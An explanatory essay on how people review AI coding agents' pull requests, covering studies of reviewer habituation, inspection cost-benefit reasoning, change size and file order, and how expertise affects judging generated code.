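*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for declining scrutiny in code review. It studied the 400 people in AIDev, the public dataset of agent-written pull requests, who had each submitted at least ten reviews of agents' work. They submitted 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025, and the study compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones.

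| Measure | Earliest reviews | Latest reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Line comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |
| Median time from opening to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

The first four rows compare the first and last tenths of the reviews, and the fifth compares each reviewer's earlier and later halves. Approval rose by 14.5 percentage points, line comments fell by 22%, and the wait became about 3.5 times as long.

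The 14.5-point difference overstates the change in a typical reviewer because it compares the two extreme tenths. Between the earlier and later halves, approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the average reviewer's own rate rose by 6.1 points. About half of the reviewers (52%) became more approving, 28% became less so, and 20% did not change. It is also unclear whether the paper split each person's own history into tenths or pooled everyone's reviews by running number. If it pooled them, the last tenth contains only the busiest reviewers, and some of the 14.5-point difference would be between people.

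The approval rate is the share of reviews that approve a change, and one pull request can have several reviews. If a reviewer comments on two versions of a change and approves the third, the rate for that change is 33%. If the next change needs only one round of comments, its rate is 50%, although the reviewer approved both changes in the end. Reviews that only commented fell from about 61% of the first tenth to 52% of the last, which accounts for most of the rise in approvals. Some of that rise could therefore mean that agents' changes needed fewer rounds.

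Yu and colleagues conclude that code waited longer in the queue while reviewers spent less time inspecting it. But the recorded wait doesn't separate queue time from inspection time, and they describe a growing backlog as only one possible reason the wait increased.

### What the controls leave open

The researchers tested several other explanations for the rise in approvals, including calendar time. They modelled each reviewer's approvals using both the number of reviews so far and the date. The number of reviews had a positive effect for 65% of the 343 reviewers whose data allowed the analysis, and the date did for 46%, about the share expected by chance.

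This evidence is weaker than it appears because each person's review count rises over time. The typical reviewer had 17 reviews, which is very little data for telling the two trends apart. The analysis also left out 57 people who always gave the same verdict, 52 of whom had never approved anything.

The size of agents' pull requests barely changed over the period, so shorter changes do not explain why reviewers approved more. Yu and colleagues take this to mean that the changes were no easier, but changes of the same size can differ in difficulty, as twenty lines of documentation and twenty lines of payment code do.

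They also collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same repositories. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' work 30.7% of the time and people's work 37.8% of the time. By June, the rate for people's work had fallen to 29.1%. The rate for agents' work was 10 points higher that month and reached 41.7% in July. If reviewers had become more lenient overall, both rates should have risen.

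A change in who did which work could produce the same pattern. Suppose reviewers approve 50% of easy changes and 20% of hard ones. If people and agents each submit 50 easy and 50 hard changes, both have an approval rate of 35%. If developers then give agents most of the easy work, so that agents submit 80 easy and 20 hard changes and people submit 20 easy and 80 hard ones, the agents' rate rises to 44% and the people's falls to 26%, even though reviewers still approve easy and hard changes at the same rates. The comparison is also between whole groups, because only 26 reviewers had enough data on agents' pull requests in both periods to follow individually.

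Finally, the researchers checked whether improvements in a single agent explained the rise in approval. Among people who had reviewed several agents, approval rose by 9 to 10 points for each of GitHub's Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Cognition's Devin. It fell for the editor Cursor, but that figure comes from only ten people. The similar rises suggest that the reviewers changed, but all four agents were updated during 2025, and several improving at once could produce the same pattern. In the full set of reviewers, the increase was clear only for Copilot, at 9.1 points (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 12.3), while Devin's 3.8-point rise could be due to chance.

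None of these tests rules out better prompts as another explanation. Many people who review agents' pull requests prompted the agents themselves, and after thirty tasks they probably write clearer requests. Selection may also matter, because people who found an agent's work poor may have stopped using it before their tenth review.

Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved. They still favour habituation as the explanation because the reviewers whose approval rate rose most also cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.556). Those whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those whose rate was stable commented about as much as before. They argue that reviewers with good reason to trust the agents more would approve more often but inspect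 the code just as closely.

But a careful reviewer who finds fewer problems also writes fewer comments and approves more often, so better code would produce the same correlation. The study is reasonable evidence that many people became more approving of agents' work as they reviewed more of it, but much weaker evidence that they were wrong to do so.

### Approving more and interrupting more

Data from Claude Code show a similar shift in how people supervise an agent while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for users with around 10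 sessions.

One interpretation is that people become less vigilant and stop looking at individual steps because nothing has gone wrong so far, as the complacency research would predict. Anthropic prefers the interpretation that experienced users have switched to supervision by exception, where they let the agent work, watch what it does, and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, people who had stopped paying attention would interrupt less.

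Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 answered both times. Most felt they spent less time on most development tasks, with a modest shift from creating code to verifying it. The researchers propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing AI, evaluating its output and correcting it. The findings are perceptions from before coding agents were common, and they don't show how well engineers supervise AI.

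The higher interruption rate has simpler explanations too. Users who approve every step can stop the agent by refusing a request, but users who have turned off approval requests can only interrupt it. Turns may also cover more work without pauses for approval, which gives users more chances to interrupt. Anthropic doesn't report interruptions per step, which could fall even as interruptions per turn rise. For example, if a user interrupts 5% of turns that contain five steps each and later 9% of turns that contain fifteen, the rate per step has fallen by 40%.

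Many interruptions are also unrelated to catching mistakes. When Claude classified 500,000 of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%, and interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In others, the user already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

The comparison by experience has the same selection problem as the pull request study. Anthropic included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and published in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted more autonomy from the start. Anthropic also notes that manual approval is the default setting, which new users may not have changed yet, and that experienced users may attempt harder tasks.

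Interruption rates can't distinguish the two readings, because they don't show whether people interrupt when the agent is going wrong and leave it alone when it isn't. Even good supervision by exception catches only errors that are visible while the agent is running.

### When looking is worth the cost

Whether a reviewer should look less at a reliable agent's work depends on what looking achieves. Let *p* be the chance that a change has a defect, *d* the chance that inspection finds it, *L* the loss if it gets through, and *c* the cost of inspecting. Inspection pays when

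p × d × L > c

Suppose inspecting a change to the shop costs $30 of a developer's time and finds 30% of defects, and a missed defect costs $2,000 on average. Inspection breaks even when 5% of changes are defective, since 0.05 × 0.3 × $2,000 is $30. If 20% of the agent's changes are defective, each inspection prevents an expected $120 in losses and is clearly worthwhile. If the rate falls to 2%, each inspection prevents an expected $12 in losses, which is less than it costs, so a developer who stops inspecting is not being complacent.

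Whether a change is worth inspecting depends as much on the loss a defect would cause as on the agent's reliability. A defect in the payment code might cost $100,000, so inspecting changes to that code is worthwhile even if only one in a thousand is defective. Inspecting changes to the wording of a help page may never be worthwhile.

The formula treats review as a yes-or-no choice, although reviewers can also choose how deeply to inspect, and it leaves out that review spreads knowledge of the code. The greater difficulty in practice is that reviewers don't know *p*. They have to estimate it from the defects they have seen, and the number they see depends on how carefully they look.

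### How looking less makes an agent seem better

Suppose 20% of an agent's changes are defective. A reviewer catches 30% of the defects, and developers later trace 10% of the rest back to the change that caused them. The reviewer knows of the defects caught (6% of all changes) and those traced later (10% of the remaining 14%, or 1.4%), so the agent appears to have a defect rate of 7.4%. If the reviewer starts to skim and catches only 10%, the figures become 2% and 1.8%, and the agent appears to have a defect rate of 3.8%.

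| Per 1,000 changes | Catches 30% | Catches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Defective changes | 200 | 200 |
| Caught in review | 60 | 20 |
| Missed, then traced back later | 14 | 18 |
| Known to the reviewer | 74 | 38 |
| Never traced back | 126 | 162 |

The agent hasn't changed, but it seems about twice as good to the reviewer. In the shop example, 7.4% is above the 5% break-even point and 3.8% is below it. A reviewer who trusts the lower figure will decide that inspection is no longer worth its cost, although at the true rate of 20% it is worth four times its cost. If they then stop inspecting altogether, the apparent rate falls to 2%, which seems to confirm the decision.

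A real improvement can also produce an apparent rate of 3.8%, for example if the reviewer still catches 30% of defects and the agent's true defect rate falls from 20% to about 10.3%. This makes the pull request study by Yu and colleagues hard to interpret, because fewer objections could mean better code or less checking. The reviewers themselves would have had trouble telling which.

The size of the illusion depends on how many missed defects people trace back. If people traced all of them, the reviewer would see the true 20% even after checking very little. The 10% in the example is invented, but tracing seems unreliable, since developers often repair a flaw in a new pull request without linking it to the old one. Nobody appears to have measured whether code reviewers fall into this loop. The calculation assumes that reviewers judge an agent mainly by the defects they know of, which may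 not hold for someone who reads widely about agents' failures.

Yu and colleagues recommend dashboards that show reviewers how their approval rate has changed alongside later defect data. These would help with defects that eventually surface and can be linked to an approval, but they would miss the defects in the last row of the table, which are the ones that cause the illusion.

### The case for less human inspection

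In *The End of Code Review*, software engineering researcher Martin Monperrus (2026) argues that developers should accept the decline in inspection. He claims that agents can now serve every purpose of code review, from finding defects to spreading knowledge, at lower cost than people. He proposes that an independent agent review most changes. People would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code where the law requires a named person, and would step in when an agent reports uncertainty.

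He argues that human review of agent-written code offers no real assurance, because the code looks right, the tests pass and careful scrutiny takes too much effort. That would put *d* in the formula above close to zero. He also argues that as reviewing agents find more defects, fewer remain for a person to catch, while the cost of a person's time stays the same. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, according to a study he cites. He concludes that the point at which human review is no longer worth its cost "has already been reached".

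Monperrus's reasoning is sound, but his conclusion depends on numbers he doesn't supply. In the shop example, if a reviewing agent removes 80% of the defects, 4% of changes are still defective and human inspection is no longer worthwhile. If it removes 70%, 6% are defective and inspection is worthwhile. His paper offers no new data. It relies on benchmark scores and studies of automated review tools, neither of which measure how many defects remain after an agent's review. Maintainers refused about half the patches that had passed a benchmark's tests, which is a reason to doubt that benchmark scores can show whether human inspection is still worthwhile.

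The claim that human review provides no assurance is too strong. The work cited for it dates from 2015, so it can't be evidence about agents' code. Participants who searched short, unfamiliar programs found about two-thirds of the planted faults. People who rubber-stamp find almost nothing, but that reflects how they review, and they might find much more if they had fewer changes to read.

The feedback problem is harder for his proposal to avoid. If a team hands review to agents, it can find out that they miss too much only through later failures or from people who still inspect some of the code. Calling in a person when the agent reports doubt doesn't help with errors it makes without reporting any. An agent that didn't take the shop's ownership rule into account is unlikely to report doubt about it. Research on automation bias suggests that people will also miss the flaw, because they tend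 to overlook problems an aid doesn't flag.

Monperrus recognises that a reviewing agent may approve a defect without flagging it, and that models of the same family may miss the same defects. He suggests requiring several different agents to agree and training them to express uncertainty. Both measures could reduce missed defects, but the team would still need a way to count them.

His case against mandatory human review of everything is stronger. Someone who must approve forty harmless changes a day has the kind of workload that breeds complacency, and may have little attention left for the forty-first. Anthropic similarly argues against requiring people to approve every agent action, which it expects to create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells the agent in question, but the research on complacency supports a similar conclusion. Reviewers could therefore catch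 more defects by inspecting fewer changes, if they choose the ones where a defect would do the most harm and read those properly.

A team can inspect less and still find out what it is missing by closely rechecking a random sample of approved changes, whatever the agent or first reviewer thought of them. In the example where the reviewer skims, 18 of every 100 changes go in with a defect the reviewer missed. If the recheck finds 60% of those defects, it will find about 11 in a sample of 100, compared with about two through later tracing.

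A sample that small can't distinguish a 4% defect rate from a 6% one, which would take well over a thousand rechecks. The difference matters little for ordinary changes, because at either rate the wrong choice about inspection costs the shop about $6 per change. By comparison, a team that has stopped inspecting because it believes its defect rate is 3.8%, when it is actually 20%, loses $90 per change.

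## How the size of a change affects review

The usual advice is to keep a review under about 400 lines. The study behind that number is too weak to support an exact limit, but later research shows that reviewers comment less on each file as a change grows, and less on files near the end of the list. It is much less clear that splitting a large change helps reviewers find more of its flaws.

### The source of the 400-line rule

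Duerschmid's *Modern Code Review*, part of an online textbook, teaches a "400-Line Rule" that reviewers become far less effective once a pull request exceeds 200 to 400 lines. The rule comes from a study that SmartBear, a company that sells code-review software, ran at Cisco. In the ten months up to May 2006, 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change to Cisco's teleconferencing product, MeetingPlace, before it entered the shared code. They used SmartBear's own review tool, which automatically recorded the lines under review, the time spent and the defects logged.

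SmartBear's summary on CMCrossroads, *largest case study code reviews ever*, covers 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines. It measures effectiveness by defect density, or defects found per 1,000 lines. Density fell sharply in reviews of more than 200 lines, so SmartBear called 200 a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum. It also advised reviewers to read no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and concluded that anyone reading more than 1,000 an hour probably wasn't looking at the code at all.

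According to the study's full chapter, as described by Conley in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, SmartBear did not fully trust the logged defects, so it picked 300 reviews at random and read the discussions. It counted as a defect any code change that would not have happened without the review, even a renamed variable. Reviewers found an average of 32 defects per 1,000 lines, and 61% of the reviews found none. Reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour found more defects than average. In 87% of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour, defect density was below average.

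### What the Cisco figures can't show

These figures are telemetry from one product at one company, and the vendor, SmartBear, had a tool to sell. The study had no control group.

The sample contains very few large changes. In *A bogus study on code review*, wesleyac (2017) recovered 213 data points from the chart of density against size, and only two were above 400 lines. Reviewers found no defects in 147 of the reviews, and 138 of those covered 100 lines or fewer. At 32 defects per 1,000 lines, a 30-line change contains about one defect on average, so many short changes will have none. These results therefore don't contradict SmartBear's claim, although wesleyac argues that they do.

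Density is also misleading for short changes. One defect in a 20-line change gives a density of 50 defects per thousand lines, while one defect in a 400-line change gives 2.5, so short changes tend to score either zero or far above average. Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so a low density in a large change could mean that reviewers missed more or that there was less to find. Mark (2013), a developer writing on the mailing list of the open-source cloud project OpenStack, pointed out that a huge search-and-replace can be safer than a difficult one-line fix. He noted that the study accounted for this only by excluding changes of more than 10,000 lines.

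The speed limit has a simpler explanation than a threshold in human attention. SmartBear advises teams to expect about 15 defects an hour. If reviewers find defects at a constant rate, then

defects per 1,000 lines = 1,000 × defects per hour ÷ lines per hour

A reviewer who finds 15 defects an hour finds 50 per thousand lines when reading 300 lines an hour, 30 at 500 and 15 at 1,000. The density drops below the study's average of 32 at about 470 lines an hour, close to the 450 that SmartBear reported. It falls gradually, with no speed at which review stops working. On this account, reviewers of large changes find fewer defects per line mainly because they spend less time on each line.

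In about 15% of the reviews, authors had annotated their changes before the review began, and reviewers found almost no defects in those reviews. SmartBear read 300 of them and concluded that authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes. Conley suspects that the notes made reviewers less inclined to object. If an agent writes the notes and no person rereads the code, SmartBear's explanation wouldn't apply, but Conley's still could.

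### Time, fatigue and memory

At 300 lines an hour, a pull request with 900 changed lines takes three hours to read. A reviewer who approves it ten minutes after first opening it could have read only 50 lines at that pace. Reading all 900 would have required 5,400 lines an hour, 18 times as fast.

The rate of 300 lines an hour is a rough guide from human-written code of the mid-2000s, and people can read a mechanical rename much faster. But even at 1,000 lines an hour, the 900-line change would take 54 minutes to read. A ten-minute approval means the colleague either had read most of the code earlier or did not read it properly.

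Fatigue makes it harder to fit in the three hours of review. According to O'Reilly's *A Developer Does a Little Code Review*, reviewers find about one more defect every ten minutes at first, but this rate drops suddenly at around 60 minutes. SmartBear also recommends stopping after an hour, but it partly derived that figure by dividing its 400-line limit by its review speed of 400 lines an hour, so the figure is not fully independent evidence. If the one-hour limit is right, the 900-line change needs three sittings.

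Baum and others found that reviewers with greater working memory capacity, who can keep more information in mind during a task, were better at finding faults that involve several places in the code. Capacity was only weakly related to finding other kinds of faults. The number of possible connections between files also grows faster than the number of files. Three files form three pairs, and twelve form 66. Most pairs are unrelated, but a reviewer may have to look at both files to know that.

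Code in a diff can be linked to files outside it, however small the change. The change that broke the online shop's loyalty discount was only ten lines long.

### Files at the end of the list

GitHub shows changed files in alphabetical order, and most reviewers start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether a file's position affects which faults reviewers find. They asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a five-file Java change, and didn't tell them that it contained two planted faults. One was a discount rule that left out customers at membership level 2. The other was a missing "break" statement that made the program charge too much for shipping to the UK. Roughly half the participants saw the discount file first and the shipping file last, and the rest saw them the other way round.

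| Fault | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rule | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The odds of finding the discount fault were 64% lower when its file came last. The missing "break" was also found less often when its file came last, but that difference could be due to chance. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Most said afterwards that position had not affected whether they found the faults. The effect occurred even though the whole change was under 300 lines, within the 400-line rule.

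File order also affects how many comments reviewers leave in real projects. Fregnan and colleagues analysed 219,476 pull requests in Java projects and found that later files drew fewer comments, even after adjusting for the number of changed lines and whether the file was a test. *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* found the same pattern in IntelliJ IDEA, a large commercial code editor. Test files tend to come late in alphabetical order, so reviewers may reach an agent's tests when they are least attentive.

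In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) looked for damage from this pattern in 330,343 pull requests that changed more than one file. They labelled a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request to touch it changed it in a commit whose message contained a word such as "fix" or "error". The share of files with this label rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth, which is a very small effect. The label is also crude. It applied to 57% of all files, so it probably caught a lot of routine maintenance.

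Their finding on comments is stronger. Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%. If a file in a two-file change has a 30% chance of a comment, it would have about a 15% chance in a twelve-file change. The drop follows the number of other files so steadily that it is unlikely to be explained by correct code that needed no comment. Rahman and colleagues also found that files with more comments were no less likely to need a later fix, perhaps because reviewers comment most on files that already have problems.

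Changing the order in which reviewers see files may help. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) cites a test in which 29 expert reviewers made 23% more comments when files were sorted by how much attention they were likely to need than when they were sorted alphabetically. The number of comments doesn't measure how many defects the reviewers found, but they also became somewhat better at identifying the files that needed attention.

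### How large agents' changes are

In public projects, the typical agent-written pull request is about the same size as a human-written one. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compared 31,268 closed agent-written pull requests with 6,135 human-written ones. The median number of changed lines was 90 in one group and 88 in the other, and the median number of files was three in one and four in the other. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents changed fewer files than people in every quarter it covered, but the differences were negligible.

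Agarwal and colleagues note that other studies disagree about whether agents' changes are larger or smaller than people's. One reason may be that agents differ. Codex, for example, makes smaller changes than most. Median sizes also don't reflect the very large changes that are hardest to review.

Results may differ inside companies. At the company He and colleagues studied, each reviewer's load doubled, and the additional pull requests that came with AI use were also larger than before.

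*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an analysis by Destefanis and others, which found that larger changes were less likely to be merged for every agent studied. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, however, the number of files had no clear effect on merging, while each extra commit was associated with about 5% lower odds. Extra commits may be as much a result of problems as a cause, because a pull request collects more of them when reviewers keep sending it back.

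A lower merge rate for large changes doesn't show that reviewers examined them more closely. Reviewers may have found more problems in the code, or they may have put off reading it because of its length. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites another study in which one of the most common reasons agents' pull requests failed was that reviewers abandoned them.

### Whether splitting helps

Splitting a change leaves the same amount of code to read. At 300 lines an hour, three pull requests of 300 lines each still take three hours. Splitting gives reviewers places to stop, and fewer files end up far down a list. But a reviewer who spends ten minutes on every pull request, regardless of size, will spend 30 minutes on all three, which is still 1,800 lines an hour.

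di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, tested splitting with 28 professional developers and graduate students. All of them reviewed the same work on a small Java game, a feature and a refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does). Half received it as one pull request and half as two, divided by purpose. Those with the split version reported fewer problems that weren't real and looked more for context, but they found no more defects and understood the reason for the changes no better.

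With 14 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate gain in defects found. It also used human-written code. An earlier study by Tao and Kim was more favourable to splitting. Students did better on review tasks when changes were split, and took about the same time, though the study tested the researchers' own splitting method.

Both experiments separated work that served different purposes. Splitting a single feature to stay under a line limit is riskier, because a flaw may lie in how the parts fit together. Suppose the agent delivers the shop's cancellation feature as two pull requests. The first adds a function:

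```
def cancel(order_number):
    order = db.find_order(order_number)
    if minutes_since(order.placed_at) <= 30:
        order.status = "cancelled"
```

The second, a day later, adds the web page that uses it:

```
def cancel_page(request):
    require_login(request)
    cancel(request.form["order_number"])
```

The reviewer of the first pull request can reasonably assume that the page will pass in only the customer's own orders. The reviewer of the second sees that customers must log in and that the page calls a function a colleague has already approved. Each reviewer assumes that the other pull request checks ownership, but neither pull request does. In a single diff, a reviewer could follow the order number from the form to the database and see that nothing checks whether the order belongs to the customer.

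Some common advice encourages this kind of split. Duerschmid recommends stacked pull requests, a series in which each builds on the one before, such as one for database tables, one for the program logic and one for the user interface. This keeps each review short but separates the logic from the interface, and the ownership check went missing between those two.

Rahman and colleagues found weak evidence that a change can be too small. By their measure, files needed a later fix more than 60% of the time when the pull request changed two or three files, compared with 35% when it changed ten. They suggest that very small changes may give reviewers too little context. Another possible explanation is that developers make small changes mostly to files that already need frequent repair.

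Instead of a line limit, Mark proposes reviewing one logical change at a time. For the shop, that would mean reviewing the cancellation function and its page together, and moving any unrelated tidying to a separate pull request. A feature that is still too large can often be divided by what customers can do, such as cancelling whole orders first and single items later. Each part then includes its own permission rules, so a reviewer can check them without waiting for the next pull request.

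## What expertise changes

Short diffs are easier to check, but what a reviewer finds also depends on what they already know. Beginners often can't work out what generated code does, and they tend to assume it works. Experienced developers understand code better, but there is little evidence that years of experience help people notice when an AI is wrong.

### Three kinds of expertise

General programming skill, the ability to read and reason about code in any project, should help most with understanding. According to the review of 31 studies by Qiao and colleagues, novices tend to read bottom-up because they struggle to grasp a program's larger structure, while experienced developers recognise familiar patterns and more often read top-down. Skill also helps with judging code when the rule it must follow is common. A competent web developer knows that a site must check who owns an order,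 so they could catch the flaw in the online shop's cancellation code on their first day.

The same developer would probably miss the change that broke the loyalty discount, because finding that fault requires knowing the codebase. People who know the shop's code know which other files use the list of orders, so they read beyond the diff. They can also judge a change against local rules that a newcomer doesn't know.

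Experience with agents should change where a reviewer looks. Someone who has seen an agent write tests that repeat its own misunderstanding might add a test that logs in as a different customer, and skim the text corrections that the agent nearly always gets right. Long use doesn't guarantee this judgement, because reviewers learn only from the mistakes they notice. *Beyond Correctness* (Shakiba and Chaffey, 2026) cites research by Huynh and Nguyen in which familiarity with AI made students more willing to adopt its output, while knowledge about AI and a habit of verifying made them better at auditing it.

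A person can have any one of these without the others. Most studies measure only one, often using a rough substitute such as years of experience.

### Core and peripheral developers

*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) came closest to measuring knowledge of a codebase. The researchers studied 1,701 developers who had used Claude Code, Copilot, Codex or Cursor in a public GitHub project. They calculated the share of the project's closed pull requests that each developer had written or reviewed, then called roughly the top fifth core developers (390 people) and the rest peripheral (1,311). Together, the developers had 9,427 closed pull requests written with agents, from before August 2025.

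| Measure | Core | Peripheral |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pull requests per developer (mean) | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| Accepted | 72.8% | 72.3% |
| Review comments per pull request | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Comments about faults in what the code does | 24.9% | 18.3% |
| Developer edited the agent's code before merging | 28.3% | 23.5% |
| Merged with all automated checks passing | 51.2% | 43.1% |
| Merged after a check failed | 16.5% | 20.0% |
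| Merged with no checks run | 11.2% | 19.1% |

The typical developer in both groups had two agent pull requests, so the higher mean for peripheral developers comes from a few heavy users. Core developers gave agents more documentation and testing work, which made up 42.7% of their accepted agent pull requests. Peripheral developers divided the work almost evenly among bug fixes, new features, documentation and tests. Core developers may be choosing tasks they can check quickly, though these include writing tests, which are one of the main things reviewers rely on.

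Core and peripheral developers both commented mostly on how easy the code would be to maintain, and the mix of comment types did not differ significantly between the groups. In a sample of 340 comments, peripheral developers often suggested reorganising the code (17.6%), and core developers often suggested a different solution (18.2%). In one such comment, the reviewer asked the agent to use one of the project's own functions instead of a similar one throughout a file, which requires knowing that both exist and how they differ.

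Cynthia and colleagues report the 3.6 and 2.0 as medians, but a median of whole-number counts can't be 3.6, so the figures are probably based on averages. They also apply only to pull requests with comments, which were 22% of those accepted. The researchers counted only comments by the 1,701 developers in the study, and the projects averaged little more than one of these developers each, so many of the comments probably came from developers supervising their own agents rather than independent reviewers.

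The figures on automated checks cover pull requests that the same developer assigned to an agent and then merged. These make up 92% of the peripheral group's accepted pull requests, so most of these "peripheral" developers had permission to merge code and were not outsiders. The data include no complete newcomers, because the researchers excluded anyone who had not opened a pull request in the project before January 2025.

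The two groups also worked mostly in different projects. The 1,701 developers came from 1,391 projects, so at least 1,001 projects had no core developer in the sample. If a project has never set up automated checks, its merges will lack them no matter who does the merging. Measuring experience as a share of a project's pull requests can also mislead. The sole author of a small project counts as core, while a senior maintainer who handles 3% of a huge one may not. The data are consistent with core developers checking more carefully, but they can't establish that knowing the codebase is the reason.

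### Beginners judging generated code

Worries about beginners predate coding agents. In 2024, Prather and others observed 21 novice programmers solving a problem with AI help. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 20 of them finished the task, but those who struggled overestimated their own ability, which Prather and others called an "illusion of competence". This study and related work led to the idea that AI widens the gap between students by helping strong ones work faster and leaving weak ones further behind. *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) adds that struggling students may overestimate how often generated code is correct.

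Zi and colleagues tested whether beginners can tell what generated code does. Their 32 participants had completed one introductory Python course. For each of five problems, students read a description and worked out the correct output for three inputs, then read an AI-written function and predicted what it would return. Half of the functions were wrong.

Students predicted all three outputs correctly for 59% of the descriptions but only 32.5% of the functions, and they did worse on the faulty functions. Even when they had understood the description, they failed on the code 58% of the time. Although the researchers had told them that the code might contain bugs, 29 of the 32 students predicted at least once that it would return what they expected from the description when it returned something else. Only three said afterwards that they had assumed the code worked.

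Part of the difficulty was the language, as 18 students met Python features they didn't know. A professional wouldn't have that problem, but professionals who read an agent's description before its diff also risk reasoning about what the code is supposed to do instead of what it does.

Beginners do much better when something tells them the code is wrong. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) studied 917 students in an introductory C course who wrote prompts that an AI model turned into code. Whenever the code was correct, the system tried to replace it with a version containing a small bug, such as a loop that started one position too far along, and showed the student which test had failed. When students responded to the first such bug in a problem by editing the code, 92% fixed it without going back to the AI. When the AI's own code was wrong, often because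 the prompt had been unclear, the figure was 63%.

A failing test showed the students in that course that there was a bug, and they worked at home, where other help was available. The two studies suggest that beginners can often repair a small fault once they know about it but may not find it by reading the code. The shop's code passes every test the agent wrote despite its ownership flaw, so the tests would not alert beginners to it.

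In a study by Shakiba and Chaffey, 145 first-year students kept journals of 962 exchanges with AI tools during ordinary coursework and rated 82% of the outputs as perfect. Nobody checked these ratings, and a lower rating meant extra writing, so the students had a reason to be generous. When they stepped in, 74% of cases involved something unsuitable for the task, such as an answer that was too general, and only 17% involved an error. The course covered design and building apps from ready-made parts, so most of these judgments were not code review.

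In the journals, when the same student rated one output as slightly flawed and another as perfect, they were less confident in the first rating, by 0.43 points on a five-point scale. The researchers didn't know which outputs were actually flawed, so this doesn't show that confident students were wrong. But a student who overlooks a fault may feel surer than one who spots it.

### When experience doesn't help

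O'Brien and colleagues found that researchers with less than about four years of programming experience were more confident in the AI than in themselves, while those with more experience were more confident in themselves. The checks that participants described hardly differed with experience.

The best test of whether experience improves accuracy is an experiment with 86 programmers, two-thirds of them professionals. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants were shown short Python functions with assertions written by an AI. An assertion is a line that raises an error if a stated condition is false, here a condition on what the function returns. Participants judged whether each assertion fitted its function. Reviewers face the same task when they decide whether an agent's tests check the right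 thing.

Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the wrong ones as wrong. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. In the most extreme case, 92% recognised the correct assertion for a function that returns the items two lists share, but only 10% noticed that another assertion would fail if an item appeared twice in the first list.

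Suppose an agent writes 100 assertions and 90 are correct. People who judged as these participants did would accept about 67 of the correct ones and 5 of the wrong ones. The share of wrong assertions would fall only from 10% of those written to about 7% of those accepted, and about 23 correct assertions would be rejected.

In a study of 86 people, accuracy in judging assertions was not predicted by programming experience, Python expertise, practice with assertions or use of AI. Experience may still matter, because most participants had between one and ten years of it and a study this size could miss a moderate effect. The assertions also came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and current models may make different mistakes. Li and colleagues cite research by Lawrie and others in which people with more years of work and education understood code better. Understanding code and noticing that a plausible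 statement about it is false may be different skills.

How participants approached the task seems to have mattered more than their background. Those who correctly identified a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 for those who accepted it. In a think-aloud follow-up with ten people, relying on intuition led to the wrong answer in 7 of 12 cases.

Plain-English explanations didn't help either. Participants were less accurate with explanations that left out part of an assertion's condition than with exact ones, and more confident than with no explanation. This is especially a problem for beginners. Wang and colleagues note that beginners may rely on explanations where experienced developers prefer to inspect the code.

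Professional freelancers and engineers also missed security flaws in the experiments with coding assistants. Knowing the specific subject may protect people more than general experience does. In Perry and colleagues' study, participants with security experience copied less of the assistant's code on two of the tasks.

Years of experience and skill are different measurements. Someone can spend ten years on one kind of program without learning to reason about another, which is one reason Oertel and colleagues adjusted for both in the mutation experiment. Skill can also be hard to separate from good habits. In the website study, the students who accepted changes file by file had also started with higher quiz scores.

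### Whether future reviewers will learn to review

Many people worry that developers who rarely write code will never learn to judge it. The available measurements cover only parts of this prediction.

The most relevant result is from Shen and Tamkin, whose participants learned less about a new library in a single session when they used an AI assistant. Shakiba and Chaffey cite a study that reported weakening debugging and critical reasoning among students over several course cycles. That is closer to the worry that developers lose skills over time, but it still concerns students.

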